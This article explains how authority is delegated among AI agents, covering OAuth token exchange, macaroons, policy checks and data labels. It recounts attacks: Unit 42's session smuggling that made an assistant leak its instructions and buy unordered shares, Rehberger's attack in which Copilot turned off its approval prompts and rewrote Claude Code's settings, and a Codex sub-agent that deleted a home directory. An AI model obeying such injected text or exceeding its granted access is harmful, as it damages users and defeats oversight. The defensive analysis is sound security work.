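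On average across five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. Groups of agents that worked as equals did so in 0.7% of tasks, and teams in which supervising agents divided the work among others did so in 11.7%. The supervised teams also completed the most tasks (97.1%, against 86.1% for the groups of equals). The rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The deeper teams also made more hand-offs and had more exposure to tools, so depth may not be the only cause.

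More than 70% of the limits that the supervised teams lost were lost at the first hand-off, when the leading agent restates the task. Whether harm followed depended on the later agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the supervised teams often lost the user's limit but carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol led and a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, did the work, the teams carried out reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks. A company that tests only the leading model could therefore miss the problem.

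Xu and colleagues also had agents pass on a list of permissions that each agent could narrow but not widen. With these lists, no team carried out a reserved action, but the lists blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the tasks required, because the delegating agents could not predict what later work would need. Checking each call against the user's original request blocked at most 3.5% of required calls, but some reserved actions still went through.

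### When the sub-agent uses its own account

A lost instruction does the most damage when the sub-agent's credential allows more than the instruction did. If the document agent uses its own account, the company's careful limit of 9 actions no longer holds:

25 − 5 = 20

The invoice agent can now reach 29 actions, 20 of them outside the authority it shares with Ana. Ana has 3 permissions that the invoice agent's account lacks, so at least 17 of the 20 are also beyond her own rights. If those include reading staff contracts, Ana can ask the invoice agent for a colleague's contract and the document agent may fetch it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an agent as the caller.

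The total grows with every sub-agent that accepts the invoice agent's requests without checking who authorized them. The administrators who set up these accounts may never have considered the agents together, especially if agents can find one another automatically. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a case that the security company AppOmni disclosed in October 2025. In Now Assist, a product of the business software company ServiceNow, low-privileged agents could use agent discovery to enlist more privileged ones and extract data. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells products for this problem.

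### When every agent gets the full token

The company could instead have the invoice agent pass its own token to the document agent. If the accounting system then ignores the document agent's account, the document agent can't perform the 20 extra actions. But it can now perform all 9 actions the token allows, although it needs only one. If the token carries all of Ana's rights, the document agent can perform 12.

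Copying a token does not break the rule of attenuation, which says that authority may shrink at each step but never grow. If P₁ is the set of actions the invoice agent may perform and P₂ the set it passes on, the rule requires:

P₂ ⊆ P₁

Passing on nine actions unchanged satisfies this condition. Least privilege is stricter because it also requires the sub-agent's permissions, P₂, to include only what its job needs.

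Copying the token also gives attackers more places to steal it from, and it causes the same problems with logs and revocation as a shared account.

Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system. The sub-agent had far more authority than its job required, though here the authority came from file access rather than a token.

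The usual remedy is to give each sub-agent a new token limited to its part of the task. With separate tokens, a sub-agent's credential can still be valid when the agent above it can no longer be trusted. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers this case. If the company discovers that an attacker controls the invoice agent, for example, it has to decide whether the document agent may finish work that the invoice agent assigned.

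### When an agent trusts whatever another agent sends

Limiting the sub-agent's token does not protect the agent that called it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A user asked a financial assistant for a briefing on market news. The assistant delegated this over A2A to a research assistant that an attacker controlled. The research assistant sent back extra requests before delivering the news.

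In one demonstration, these requests looked like questions to clarify the task. The financial assistant answered them and gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In another demonstration, the assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not ordered. The researchers could follow each step in a developer's view, but in an ordinary chat window the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

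Kolhe writes that the research assistant had inherited access to the trading tool, but in Unit 42's own account, the financial assistant made the purchase with its own tool. This difference affects the choice of defence. A narrower token for the research assistant would not have prevented the purchase, because the research assistant only needed to persuade the financial assistant, which had permission to trade.

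The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warns that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can affect A. Agent software can make this worse. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that delegated text can reach a sub-agent with the same authority as a user's instruction.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in the A2A protocol and had not seen the attack outside its own tests. It reports no vendor fix, and its recommendations are for the people who build and run agents:

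- A person should approve sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence.
- The calling agent should compare incoming instructions with the original task and end the session if they diverge.
- Agents should present signed descriptions of their identity and abilities.
- Users should be able to see which tools their agent is using.

Signed descriptions stop an impostor, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they do not help when an attacker has taken over a trusted agent. The comparison with the original task could catch a share purchase during a request for news. It would be less likely to catch a plausible but false account number from a sub-agent, because an invoice agent expects to receive one. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, so the risk is higher when a company connects its agents to a supplier's.

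### When one agent can change another's settings

An agent can also gain access by changing another agent's configuration. Developers sometimes run several coding agents on the same code, such as when one reviews another's work. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on this arrangement in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. Hostile text took control of GitHub Copilot and led it to change the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it would load the new settings and run the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

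Rehberger had shown that Copilot could turn off its own requests for user approval. After some of his reports, vendors began to require the user's permission before an agent could overwrite its own settings. This did not protect an agent's settings from other agents, and Willison (2025) observed that running several agents in one environment again allowed settings to be changed without the user's permission.

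Rehberger reported the new attack to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's security team did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might look into better protections. Kaplan's *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (March 2026) described the technique as still effective, even though agents' defenses had improved.

Rehberger recommends preventing agents from accessing each other's configuration and requiring approval before an agent writes to configuration files. In Ana's company, a review of the invoice agent would therefore have to check both its permissions in the accounting system and whether it can edit any folder from which the document agent loads its instructions. If it can, it can influence how the document agent uses its 25 permissions.

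In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell developers to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges and from starting unapproved delegation without an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Read literally, the ban on changing privileges would not cover what Copilot did, because the settings belonged to another agent. Other recommendations come closer to covering it, such as separating high-risk agents and logging every privilege change.

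For Ana's request, a recorded chain of grants might look like this:

```
grant=1  from=ana               to=agent-invoice-07   actions=read_invoice,create_draft_payment  invoice=2093  expires=14:30
grant=2  from=agent-invoice-07  to=agent-document-03  actions=read_invoice                       invoice=2093  expires=14:10
```

With this record, an investigator can trace the document agent's access back to Ana. If the accounting system enforces the expiry times, neither agent keeps the access after the job. But the record does not limit how much authority an agent can delegate. The chain would be just as complete if the second line listed all 9 actions. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent can delegate authority to a sub-agent without limiting that authority and still stay within its own permissions.

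### The comparison in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how well common frameworks for building agents limit delegated authority. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system meets their standard only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority delegated to it or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and if its actions remain traceable. They consider four threats:

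- **Confused deputy:** an attacker's text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately holds.
- **Token theft and replay:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from another program.
- **Escalation through prompt injection:** an attacker's text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker controls a sub-agent that has more authority than its job needs.

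From these threats they derived eight requirements and compared three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, with the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They ran LangGraph with a fixed script in place of the model and observed which tool calls went through, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the text of the 2026-07-28 MCP specification. The table shows what each of the four systems provides by default.

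| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Each hand-off is traceable to a person's grant | No | Partly, but not between agents |
| R2. Each hand-off can narrow authority but never widen it | No | No |
| R3. A credential works only for the program that received it | No | Partly |
| R4. Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| R5. Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly or no |
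| R6. Revocation promptly reaches every point that checks access | No | Partly or no |
| R7. A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | Partly or no |
| R8. Software outside the model decides on access | No | Partly |

The three frameworks met none of the requirements and prevented none of the threats. MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials. It partly prevented token theft, because each token must name its intended server and other servers should reject it, but did not prevent the other three threats. The entries for R5 to R7 are mixed because the study rates MCP differently in its comparison of systems and in a separate comparison of standards.

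These ratings reflect missing features rather than faulty ones. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic's audit also found that LangGraph doesn't check individual calls by default. MCP mainly connects models to tools, so its lack of rules for narrowing authority between agents is less surprising than it may look in the table. But a company that relies on any of these defaults has to add the missing limits itself.

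Dantuluri and Sundi rated nine existing standards, including OAuth 2.1 and SPIFFE, against eight requirements, and none met all eight alone. By their ratings, no standard fully provides prompt revocation (R6) or a complete log (R7), so combining the standards would still leave gaps.

They also built a broker, a program between agents and tools that issues a narrower token at each hand-off and checks every call. It blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. This difference comes mostly from the setup, because the researchers programmed the version without the broker to pass one unlimited token to every agent, and the 1.5 is the average size of the assigned jobs.

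These tests did not use a live model, and the researchers have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and have not released the broker's code. Their ratings of the frameworks are easier to verify because others can inspect the same versions.

The broker limits which actions a compromised agent can perform, but not what that agent tells other agents. An attacker who controls the document agent can read invoice 2093, the only action that agent is permitted, and then give the invoice agent a false account number for the payment.

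## Tokens that name both user and agent and limit what is passed on

The document agent needs only one permission, to read invoice 2093. A copy of the invoice agent's token would give it 9 permissions, and its own account gives it 25. Ana's company can avoid giving it the extra permissions by having the login service issue a new token with fewer permissions at each hand-off. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard way to request such a token and was published by the IETF in 2020 as RFC 8693.

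### Exchanging Ana's token for a smaller one

When Ana signs in at 14:00, the login service issues a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of labelled values called claims. Without its signature, and with clock times instead of the usual count of seconds, it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "login-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "read_invoice create_draft_payment read_payslip [9 more]",
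  "may_act": { "sub": "agent-invoice-07" },
  "exp": "15:00"
}
```

The subject (sub) is the person whose rights the token carries. The issuer (iss) created the token, and the audience (aud) is the service that should accept it. In this token, both are the login service, so the accounting system should reject it. The may_act claim identifies who may act for Ana.

At 14:02, the invoice agent's program sends the login service this request, shortened here:

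```
grant_type     token exchange
subject_token  Ana's token
actor_token    the agent's own token, with "sub": "agent-invoice-07"
audience       accounting-system
scope          read_invoice create_draft_payment
```

The login service must validate both tokens. It can also compare the agent's name with the may_act claim and apply the company's rules about who may request what. Jones and colleagues let each company decide whether the requesting program must prove its identity, but warn that without such proof, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

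If everything is in order, the login service returns a new token:

```
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-invoice-07" },
  "scope": "read_invoice create_draft_payment",
  "exp": "14:07"
}
```

The act claim identifies the actor, the party using Ana's rights. The token works only at the accounting system, leaves out the 10 permissions that the task doesn't need, and expires after five minutes. The accounting system can now write a more useful log line:

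```
2026-10-05 14:02:11  account=ana  actor=agent-invoice-07  action=create_draft_payment  invoice=2093  result=allowed
```

It can also enforce a rule that only people may change a supplier's bank details, because it can tell Ana's requests from her agent's.

The agent should request a separate token for each service. A request may list several services and several scopes, but the resulting token covers every combination of the two. If the agent requests "read" and "create" at both the accounting system and the payroll system, it gets four rights, including the right to create payroll records.

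### The same token without the agent's name

An impersonation token for the same task would be identical except that it would lack the act claim, so the accounting system would treat the agent as Ana. Such a token can be just as narrow and expire just as quickly, so it would limit the damage from a manipulated agent equally well. But the log would again contain only Ana's name, and the rule about bank details would stop working.

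The company's login service determines whether it gets delegation or impersonation. A request without an actor token can only lead to impersonation. Including an actor token does not guarantee an act claim, because Jones and colleagues leave that choice to the login service's policy. A company that wants both names in its logs therefore has to check the tokens it receives.

### When a second agent joins

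The document agent cannot use the invoice agent's new token, which is for the accounting system and names a different actor. Instead, the invoice agent obtains a token with the document agent as its audience and sends it along with the job. The document agent exchanges that token for one it can use at the accounting system:

```
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "ana",
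  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-document-03",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-invoice-07" }
  },
  "scope": "read_invoice",
  "exp": "14:05"
}
```

The outer act claim identifies the current agent, and the inner one identifies the previous agent. A third agent would add another layer, but Ana would still be the subject.

### What token exchange leaves open

RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues write that it might be, and they suggest scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse, but a request doesn't have to include a scope. In their delegation example, both tokens have the same two scopes, and the new token expires 59 minutes after the old one. The scopes satisfy the rule of attenuation, but the actor can use them for longer than the old token allowed.

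A login service can add the missing rule itself. AuthHero, a small login-server project, refuses any scope absent from the original token. However, it does not accept actor tokens, so it supports only part of what Ana's company wants. Strictly comparing scope labels can also fail when the audience changes, because the same scope can mean different things at two services.

The token's record of earlier actors does little to restrict access either. Under RFC 8693, a service may base its access decision on the subject, the other top-level claims and the current actor, but earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the company trusts the document agent when the invoice agent calls it, but not when a travel agent does. The inner act claim identifies which agent made the call, but the standard forbids the accounting system to use that information when deciding access. The login service would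 have to refuse the token exchange beforehand.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two further gaps. The act claim identifies the agents but does not record which limits applied at each hand-off. An investigator who sees "read_invoice" in the final token cannot tell whether the invoice agent or the login service narrowed the permissions. The login service also writes the whole chain alone, so the invoice agent leaves no signed evidence that it delegated anything.

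The last gap matters if an attacker can get the login service to write a false delegation chain. Chiradeep (2026) described this attack, called delegation chain splicing, on the OAuth mailing list. An attacker who controls one agent presents Ana's token from one task together with another agent's token from a different task. Each token is valid alone, but if the login service does not check that they belong together, it signs a token for a delegation that never happened.

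Chiradeep proposes comparing the audience of Ana's token with the name in the actor token, so that an agent can only exchange tokens intended for it. The delegation example in RFC 8693 relies on may_act instead and would fail this test, because its subject token has the login service as its audience. Chiradeep wants both checks, and also wants the login service to decide whether the first agent may delegate to the second. Otherwise the first agent could request a token with the wrong audience.

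Ayesha Dissanayaka, who works on a related draft, replied that agents often discover during a task which sub-agents they need, so nobody can list them all in advance. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued that the implementers of each login service have to weigh these risks themselves. Chiradeep answered that implementers can't weigh risks they have never heard of, and claimed, from personal knowledge, that no mainstream login service checks whether a chain is consistent. Chiradeep also cited a 2025 vulnerability as a precedent but later conceded that it had a different cause, so splicing remains a plausible attack without a documented case.

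### Three drafts from 2026

Several proposals build on the act claim. The most modest, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), aims to make different kinds of token describe actors in the same way. It adds a label for the type of actor, such as a person or an AI agent, and has services consider the subject and the current actor as a pair. It does not specify who may act for whom. In a companion draft, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), each actor signs its own step and the target it authorized. Another companion, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (McGuinness, 2026), adds signed receipts for earlier steps.

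Liu and colleagues add a second claim with one record for each hand-off. Each record contains the two agents, the time, the permitted scope and, if the company wants it, a detailed policy. Each scope must be equal to or narrower than the one before it, the rule missing from RFC 8693. The login service can also pause a hand-off until Ana approves it. But the delegating agent's signature is optional, and without it the only evidence of the hand-off comes from the login service.

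*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the path a request has taken. It defines six profiles by combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. The evidence is either the login service's statement alone or that statement plus proofs signed by the agents. Depending on the level of disclosure, a service sees the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. Unlike RFC 8693, the draft lets a service base decisions on earlier actors if the chosen profile discloses them. Limiting disclosure addresses Lombardo's objection on the mailing list that a full chain reveals past interactions to every service that receives it.

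| Draft | Main addition | Who signs the history | Version and stated expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor profile, by McGuinness | One format for actors in several kinds of token | Login service, plus agents with a companion draft | 00, expires 1 November 2026 |
| Delegation chain, by Liu and colleagues | A record of the limits at each hand-off | Login service, plus the delegating agent if the company requires it | 00, expires 8 December 2026 |
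| Verifiable actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Rules for extending and disclosing the path | Login service, plus agents in three of the six profiles | 01, expires 17 December 2026 |

All three are individual submissions that the IETF's OAuth group has not adopted. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. At a meeting on 1 June, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, including seven on delegation, and said that was too many for one person to read. The group did not choose among them. Its chair first wanted to see discussion on the mailing list and people willing to implement a proposal. Dick Hardt, who is promoting a separate protocol, doubted that OAuth has the right foundation for agents.

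The group's July sessions, as listed by the IETF (2026), included a gap analysis for agent authorization, but no slide title names any of the three drafts. Submissions have not slowed. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group, on all subjects, by August. Kumar (2026) submitted another, which combines narrowed delegation with protection against token theft.

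A related method for carrying identity from one organisation to another is further along, and the IETF (2026) asked for final comments on it in spring 2026. McGuinness builds on this method, as do Liu and colleagues. The IETF group's charter text also lists "Complex Delegation" for automated agents as a topic. For now, a company that wants to enforce narrower tokens at every hand-off must rely on its own login service's rules or on a draft that may still change.

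### Restrictions that nobody can remove

With token exchange, an agent must request each narrower token from the login service. Chiradeep notes that this slows down long chains, and that an outage of the login service would stop all delegation between agents. Macaroons, tokens that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, avoid these requests because the holder can narrow them without contacting another service.

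They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose the invoice agent has a macaroon for its 9 actions, and the accounting system holds the secret key K behind it. The macaroon contains a token number and the code s0. Before passing it on, the invoice agent's program adds three restrictions:

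```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = read_invoice")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "invoice = 2093")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 14:10")
```

Each code is the key for the next one. The document agent receives the token number, the three restrictions and s3, but none of the earlier codes. It can add a fourth restriction by using s3 as the key. But to remove the time limit it would need s2, which it cannot calculate from s3. It also cannot change "2093" to another number, because it would need an earlier code to recalculate the ones that follow.

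When the document agent presents the macaroon, the accounting system repeats the calculation from K and the token number and compares the result with s3. If they match, it checks that the request meets all three restrictions. It does not have to contact the login service.

The accounting system needs K, though, and anyone who steals K can create macaroons with no restrictions. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. The login service signs the original token and includes a one-time private key. A holder who adds a restriction signs it with that key and replaces the key with a new one for the next holder. Any service can check the signatures with the login service's public key, which cannot be used to create tokens.

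Neither format forces an agent to add restrictions. If the invoice agent adds some but also passes on the old version by mistake, the new restrictions are useless. Okta writes that the issuer of such tokens gets proof of who added each restriction. A basic macaroon does not provide this proof, because its codes show only that someone holding the token added the restriction. Identifying the agent requires a signature made with its own key.

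A narrowed token also cannot be widened later, which is a problem when an agent misjudges what a job needs, as in the *MasDrift* tests. If the document agent finds that it also needs the matching purchase order, it has to ask the invoice agent for another token.

Okta, which sells a competing approach based on token exchange, reports that no major identity provider supports macaroons or Biscuit natively. Ana's company would probably have to build this part itself.

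### Naming a single invoice

A macaroon can name invoice 2093, but an ordinary OAuth scope usually cannot. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, let a program describe what it wants in more detail. The agent's program could include this in its request:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice",
    "locations": ["accounting-system"],
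    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "2093"
  },
  {
    "type": "draft_payment",
    "locations": ["accounting-system"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "2093",
    "max_amount": "1840.00 EUR"
  }
]
```

Each entry pairs an action with a specific resource. The login service can show Ana these details when it asks for her approval, then put the version she approves into the token for the accounting system to enforce. A manipulated agent could not then use this token to read another supplier's invoices.

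The extension defines the general structure and several common fields, but each service must define its own types and any special fields, such as max_amount in this example. If the accounting system offers no type for draft payments, the agent can't request one. The accounting system must also check every request against the token. If it ignores the identifier, a token for invoice 2093 would also work for other invoices.

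The IETF has not fully connected this extension with delegation. According to Lombardo's message in the thread with Chiradeep, OAuth specialist Aaron Parecki proposed in December 2025 to make these details a more visible part of token exchange. A presentation at the OAuth group's July sessions also covered how services could advertise the details they accept.

### Stolen and outdated tokens

A narrow token can still be stolen, but the audience claim limits where a thief can use it. If an attacker controls the document archive and obtains a token intended for it, the accounting system should still reject that token. This works only if tokens have an audience and services check it, and the JWT format makes the claim optional. A token that lists three services as audiences can be used at all three.

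The Model Context Protocol's ban on passing tokens through depends on the same check. If the server behind Ana's agent needs data from the accounting system, it can get the separate token the ban requires through token exchange.

Proof of possession stops a thief from using a stolen token at its intended service, which an audience restriction alone cannot do. In DPoP, the version designed for ordinary web requests, the agent's program creates a key pair, and the login service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the program signs a short message containing the request's type and address, the time and a number it uses only once. The accounting system checks this signature against the fingerprint, so a copied token is useless without the private key. A similar method ties the token to the program's mutual TLS certificate.

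In July 2026 feedback on a draft that leaves DPoP optional, Parecki (2026) called token theft a realistic threat to long-running desktop programs. He suggested requiring DPoP for programs that have no other way to prove their identity. But an attacker who controls the agent's computer may be able to use the DPoP private key as well as the token, and DPoP does not protect against prompt injection.

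Expiry limits how long a stolen token remains useful. The draft that Parecki reviewed set a minimum lifetime of one hour, which he found unusual because most OAuth guidance recommends minutes. Even with a five-minute lifetime, a thief sending ten requests per second could make 3,000 requests before the token expires.

A short token lifetime gives little protection if the thief also has a refresh token. Jones and colleagues do not expect login services to issue one after a typical exchange, but they allow it for work that continues without the user. Chiradeep warns that an agent could still use a refresh token to get new access after Ana withdraws its delegation, because OAuth's refresh procedure does not require the agent to present Ana's original token or its own again. The login service should check at each refresh that Ana's consent still applies.

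Cancelling Ana's original token does not by itself cancel the tokens that the login service derived from it, because token exchange does not link the new tokens to the old one. If she withdraws her consent at 14:03, the document agent can keep reading until its token expires at 14:05. The accounting system could check every token with the login service, or subscribe to notices of withdrawn tokens. Checking every token gives up the main advantage of offline verification, so a company may do so only for actions such as payments and rely on expiry for the rest.

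### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service that held their customer records, and Drift stored the tokens for these connections. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers exported data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

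Salesloft later reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June and then obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. The tokens were valid for connections that Salesforce customers had approved, so the attackers did not need to manipulate the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce.

Salesloft and Salesforce ended the attackers' access on 20 August, 12 days after the attack began, by revoking all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. With five-minute tokens and no refresh tokens, the attackers would have needed 3,456 tokens in a row to keep access to one customer for that long. They could have done this only if they still controlled the place where new tokens arrived. But Drift answered visitors at all hours and could not ask an employee to sign in every five minutes, which is why services like it keep refresh tokens.

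Proof of possession might have made the stolen tokens useless if Drift had kept the private keys apart from the tokens, somewhere the intruder could not reach. An audience check would not have helped, because the attackers used the tokens at Salesforce, the service they were issued for. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss even if other protections failed. A chat agent may need to look up a contact or record a new one, but it has little reason to export a company's support cases.

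### A valid token for a forged invoice

Even a token with all these limits does not protect Ana's company from a forged invoice. If invoice 2093 is forged, the accounting system still accepts the agent's token, because Ana did authorize a draft payment for that invoice.

The company could add the recipient's account number to the token's authorization details, but the number has to come from a source the forger cannot change, such as the supplier's existing record. If the agent's program copies the number from the invoice, the token will authorize a payment to the forger's account.

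A signed chain of agents has the same limit. If an attacker gets the document agent to report a false account number, every signature in the chain is still genuine. The draft by Prasad and colleagues explicitly excludes the safety of what agents send one another and the business rules for using it.

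## Checking each action against the user's rights and the task

A narrow token limits which operations an agent can perform at a service, but a permitted call may still not fit what Ana asked for. Her company can test for this by putting a policy check between the agent and its tools. Each time the model requests a tool, the surrounding program sends the request to the check and runs the tool only if the check allows it. Mellafe Zuvic found that common agent frameworks leave this check out by default.

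The check receives the user, the agent, the task, the proposed action and the action's arguments, such as an invoice number. The token identifies Ana and the agent, and the program creates a record of the task when Ana types her request. The model supplies only the action and the arguments. If the model could also choose the task, text in an invoice could make it choose a task with more permissions.

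The check allows a call only if all three sets of permissions contain it:

action ∈ P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task

When Ana asks for a draft payment for invoice 2093, P_task has two entries, one for reading the invoice and one for creating a draft payment for it. Each entry specifies invoice 2093 as well as the operation, whereas an ordinary OAuth scope usually cannot specify an individual invoice.

| Ana's request | Call the model proposes | Ana may | Agent may | Task needs it | Decision |
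|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Draft the payment for invoice 2093" | Create a draft payment for 2093 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| "Get invoice 2093 paid today" | Approve the payment for 2093 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| "Draft the payment for invoice 2107" | Delete a colleague's draft for 2107 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Getting an invoice paid requires an approval, so only the check against Ana's own rights stops that call. The deletion is one of the nine actions that both Ana and the agent may perform, so a check that compared only their rights would allow it.

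The check works only if the agent has no other way to reach the accounting system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies an old standard under which the component that does the checking must run on every access, be impossible for attackers to alter, and be small enough for people to verify. It would fail the first condition if the agent could make calls through Ana's browser session. A permitted request for one invoice might also return the supplier's whole record, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends controlling how much of a tool's output reaches the model.

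### Why one check at the start is not enough

A check at every call can look up Ana's current rights and count the drafts the agent has already created. If the company instead checks only once, when Ana's task begins, and gives the agent a fixed list of permitted actions, that list can be out of date within minutes. Ana may lose her right to draft payments, or a colleague may pay the invoice. And if the list includes creating drafts, the agent could create more even after it has created the one draft payment the task needs.

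The agent also reads new text as it works. At 14:00 its input contains only Ana's request, but by 14:01 it may also contain a supplier's invoice, and the agent may follow the supplier's instructions in its next call. Siu and colleagues therefore require verification at each step, since a violation at one step corrupts what the agent relies on later.

A system that checks every call can still rely on old information. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) warns that a policy may permit a call even when the evidence behind the task is out of date or no longer has a source. If the agent confirmed a delivery at 14:00 and the warehouse corrected the record at 14:05, a draft payment at 14:10 still passes unless the check looks up the delivery again.

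*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing individual calls from maintaining least privilege throughout a task. Once the agent has read invoice 2093, it may never need to read it again. If the entry stays in P_task, a later read passes the check even when an attacker's text caused it. The company can remove each entry once the agent has finished with it, but it has to know when that is.

### A permitted payment to an attacker's account

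A forged invoice gets past this check, as it gets past a narrow token, because all three sets contain the draft payment regardless of its account number. Some systems therefore also track where each value came from.

Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that orders ingredients for dinner and follows an instruction on the recipe page to use a particular payment method. Paying for the ingredients serves the user's task, but the choice of payment method came from a website, and they class this as a violation. Yet their combined formula allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would allow this payment. They added the exception for requests such as "follow this recipe", where the user wants the agent to do what a website says. Ana's request is just as ambiguous. She wants the agent to take the amount from the invoice, but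 not the account number.

A program can make that distinction by labeling everything in the invoice "outside" and the account number in the supplier's existing record "company". The check then accepts an amount with either label but requires the recipient's account to be labeled "company". A value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels.

Language models make this difficult. Once the invoice is in the model's input, any word the model writes might depend on it, so all its output should carry the "outside" label. The check would then refuse every payment to an account number that the model had written. CaMeL, an earlier research system, avoids this problem by using two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other reads outside text but cannot call tools. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack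 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. These figures are for OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) rates CaMeL's control over data flow as full. But in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) got CaMeL to give a stranger access to a simulated house. The owner asked the agent to admit a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent used that one. The sequence of tool calls was exactly what the owner wanted. A label would have helped little, because the owner had named the message as the source.

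Labels are also only as reliable as the person or program that assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally trust whatever the user types. If Ana pastes part of a supplier's email into her request, the system gives the supplier's text the same label as her own words.

### Two agents with different tokens

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, also divide the work in two. In their system, a trusted agent holds a token with all the user's rights but does not read outside text unless the user approves it. An untrusted agent reads that text, and by default its token permits nothing. Ana's invoice would go through these steps:

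1. The trusted agent requests invoice 2093. The surrounding program stores the text and gives the agent only a placeholder, #DATA0.
2. The trusted agent asks for the amount and account number in #DATA0. The program starts an untrusted agent, which reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. The program replaces the values with #DATA1 and #DATA2, and the trusted agent puts these into its request for a draft payment.
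4. The untrusted agent has no right to draft payments, so the program pauses and shows Ana the values, their source and their intended use.

A hidden instruction to look up Ana's salary fails at step 2, because the agent that reads it cannot open payslips. A forged account number reaches step 4, where Ana has to notice it. The program also warns the user before the trusted agent follows outside text as instructions, for example when someone asks it to install software by following a web guide.

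Tool developers decide which results are trusted and which operations are sensitive, and users can change a source's trust level when an alert appears. Kim and colleagues wrote these policies by hand for their experiments. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models that have since been superseded. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and in 95% to 100% of the command-line tasks from a second benchmark, AgentBench OS. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the attack success rate was 0% on both benchmarks.

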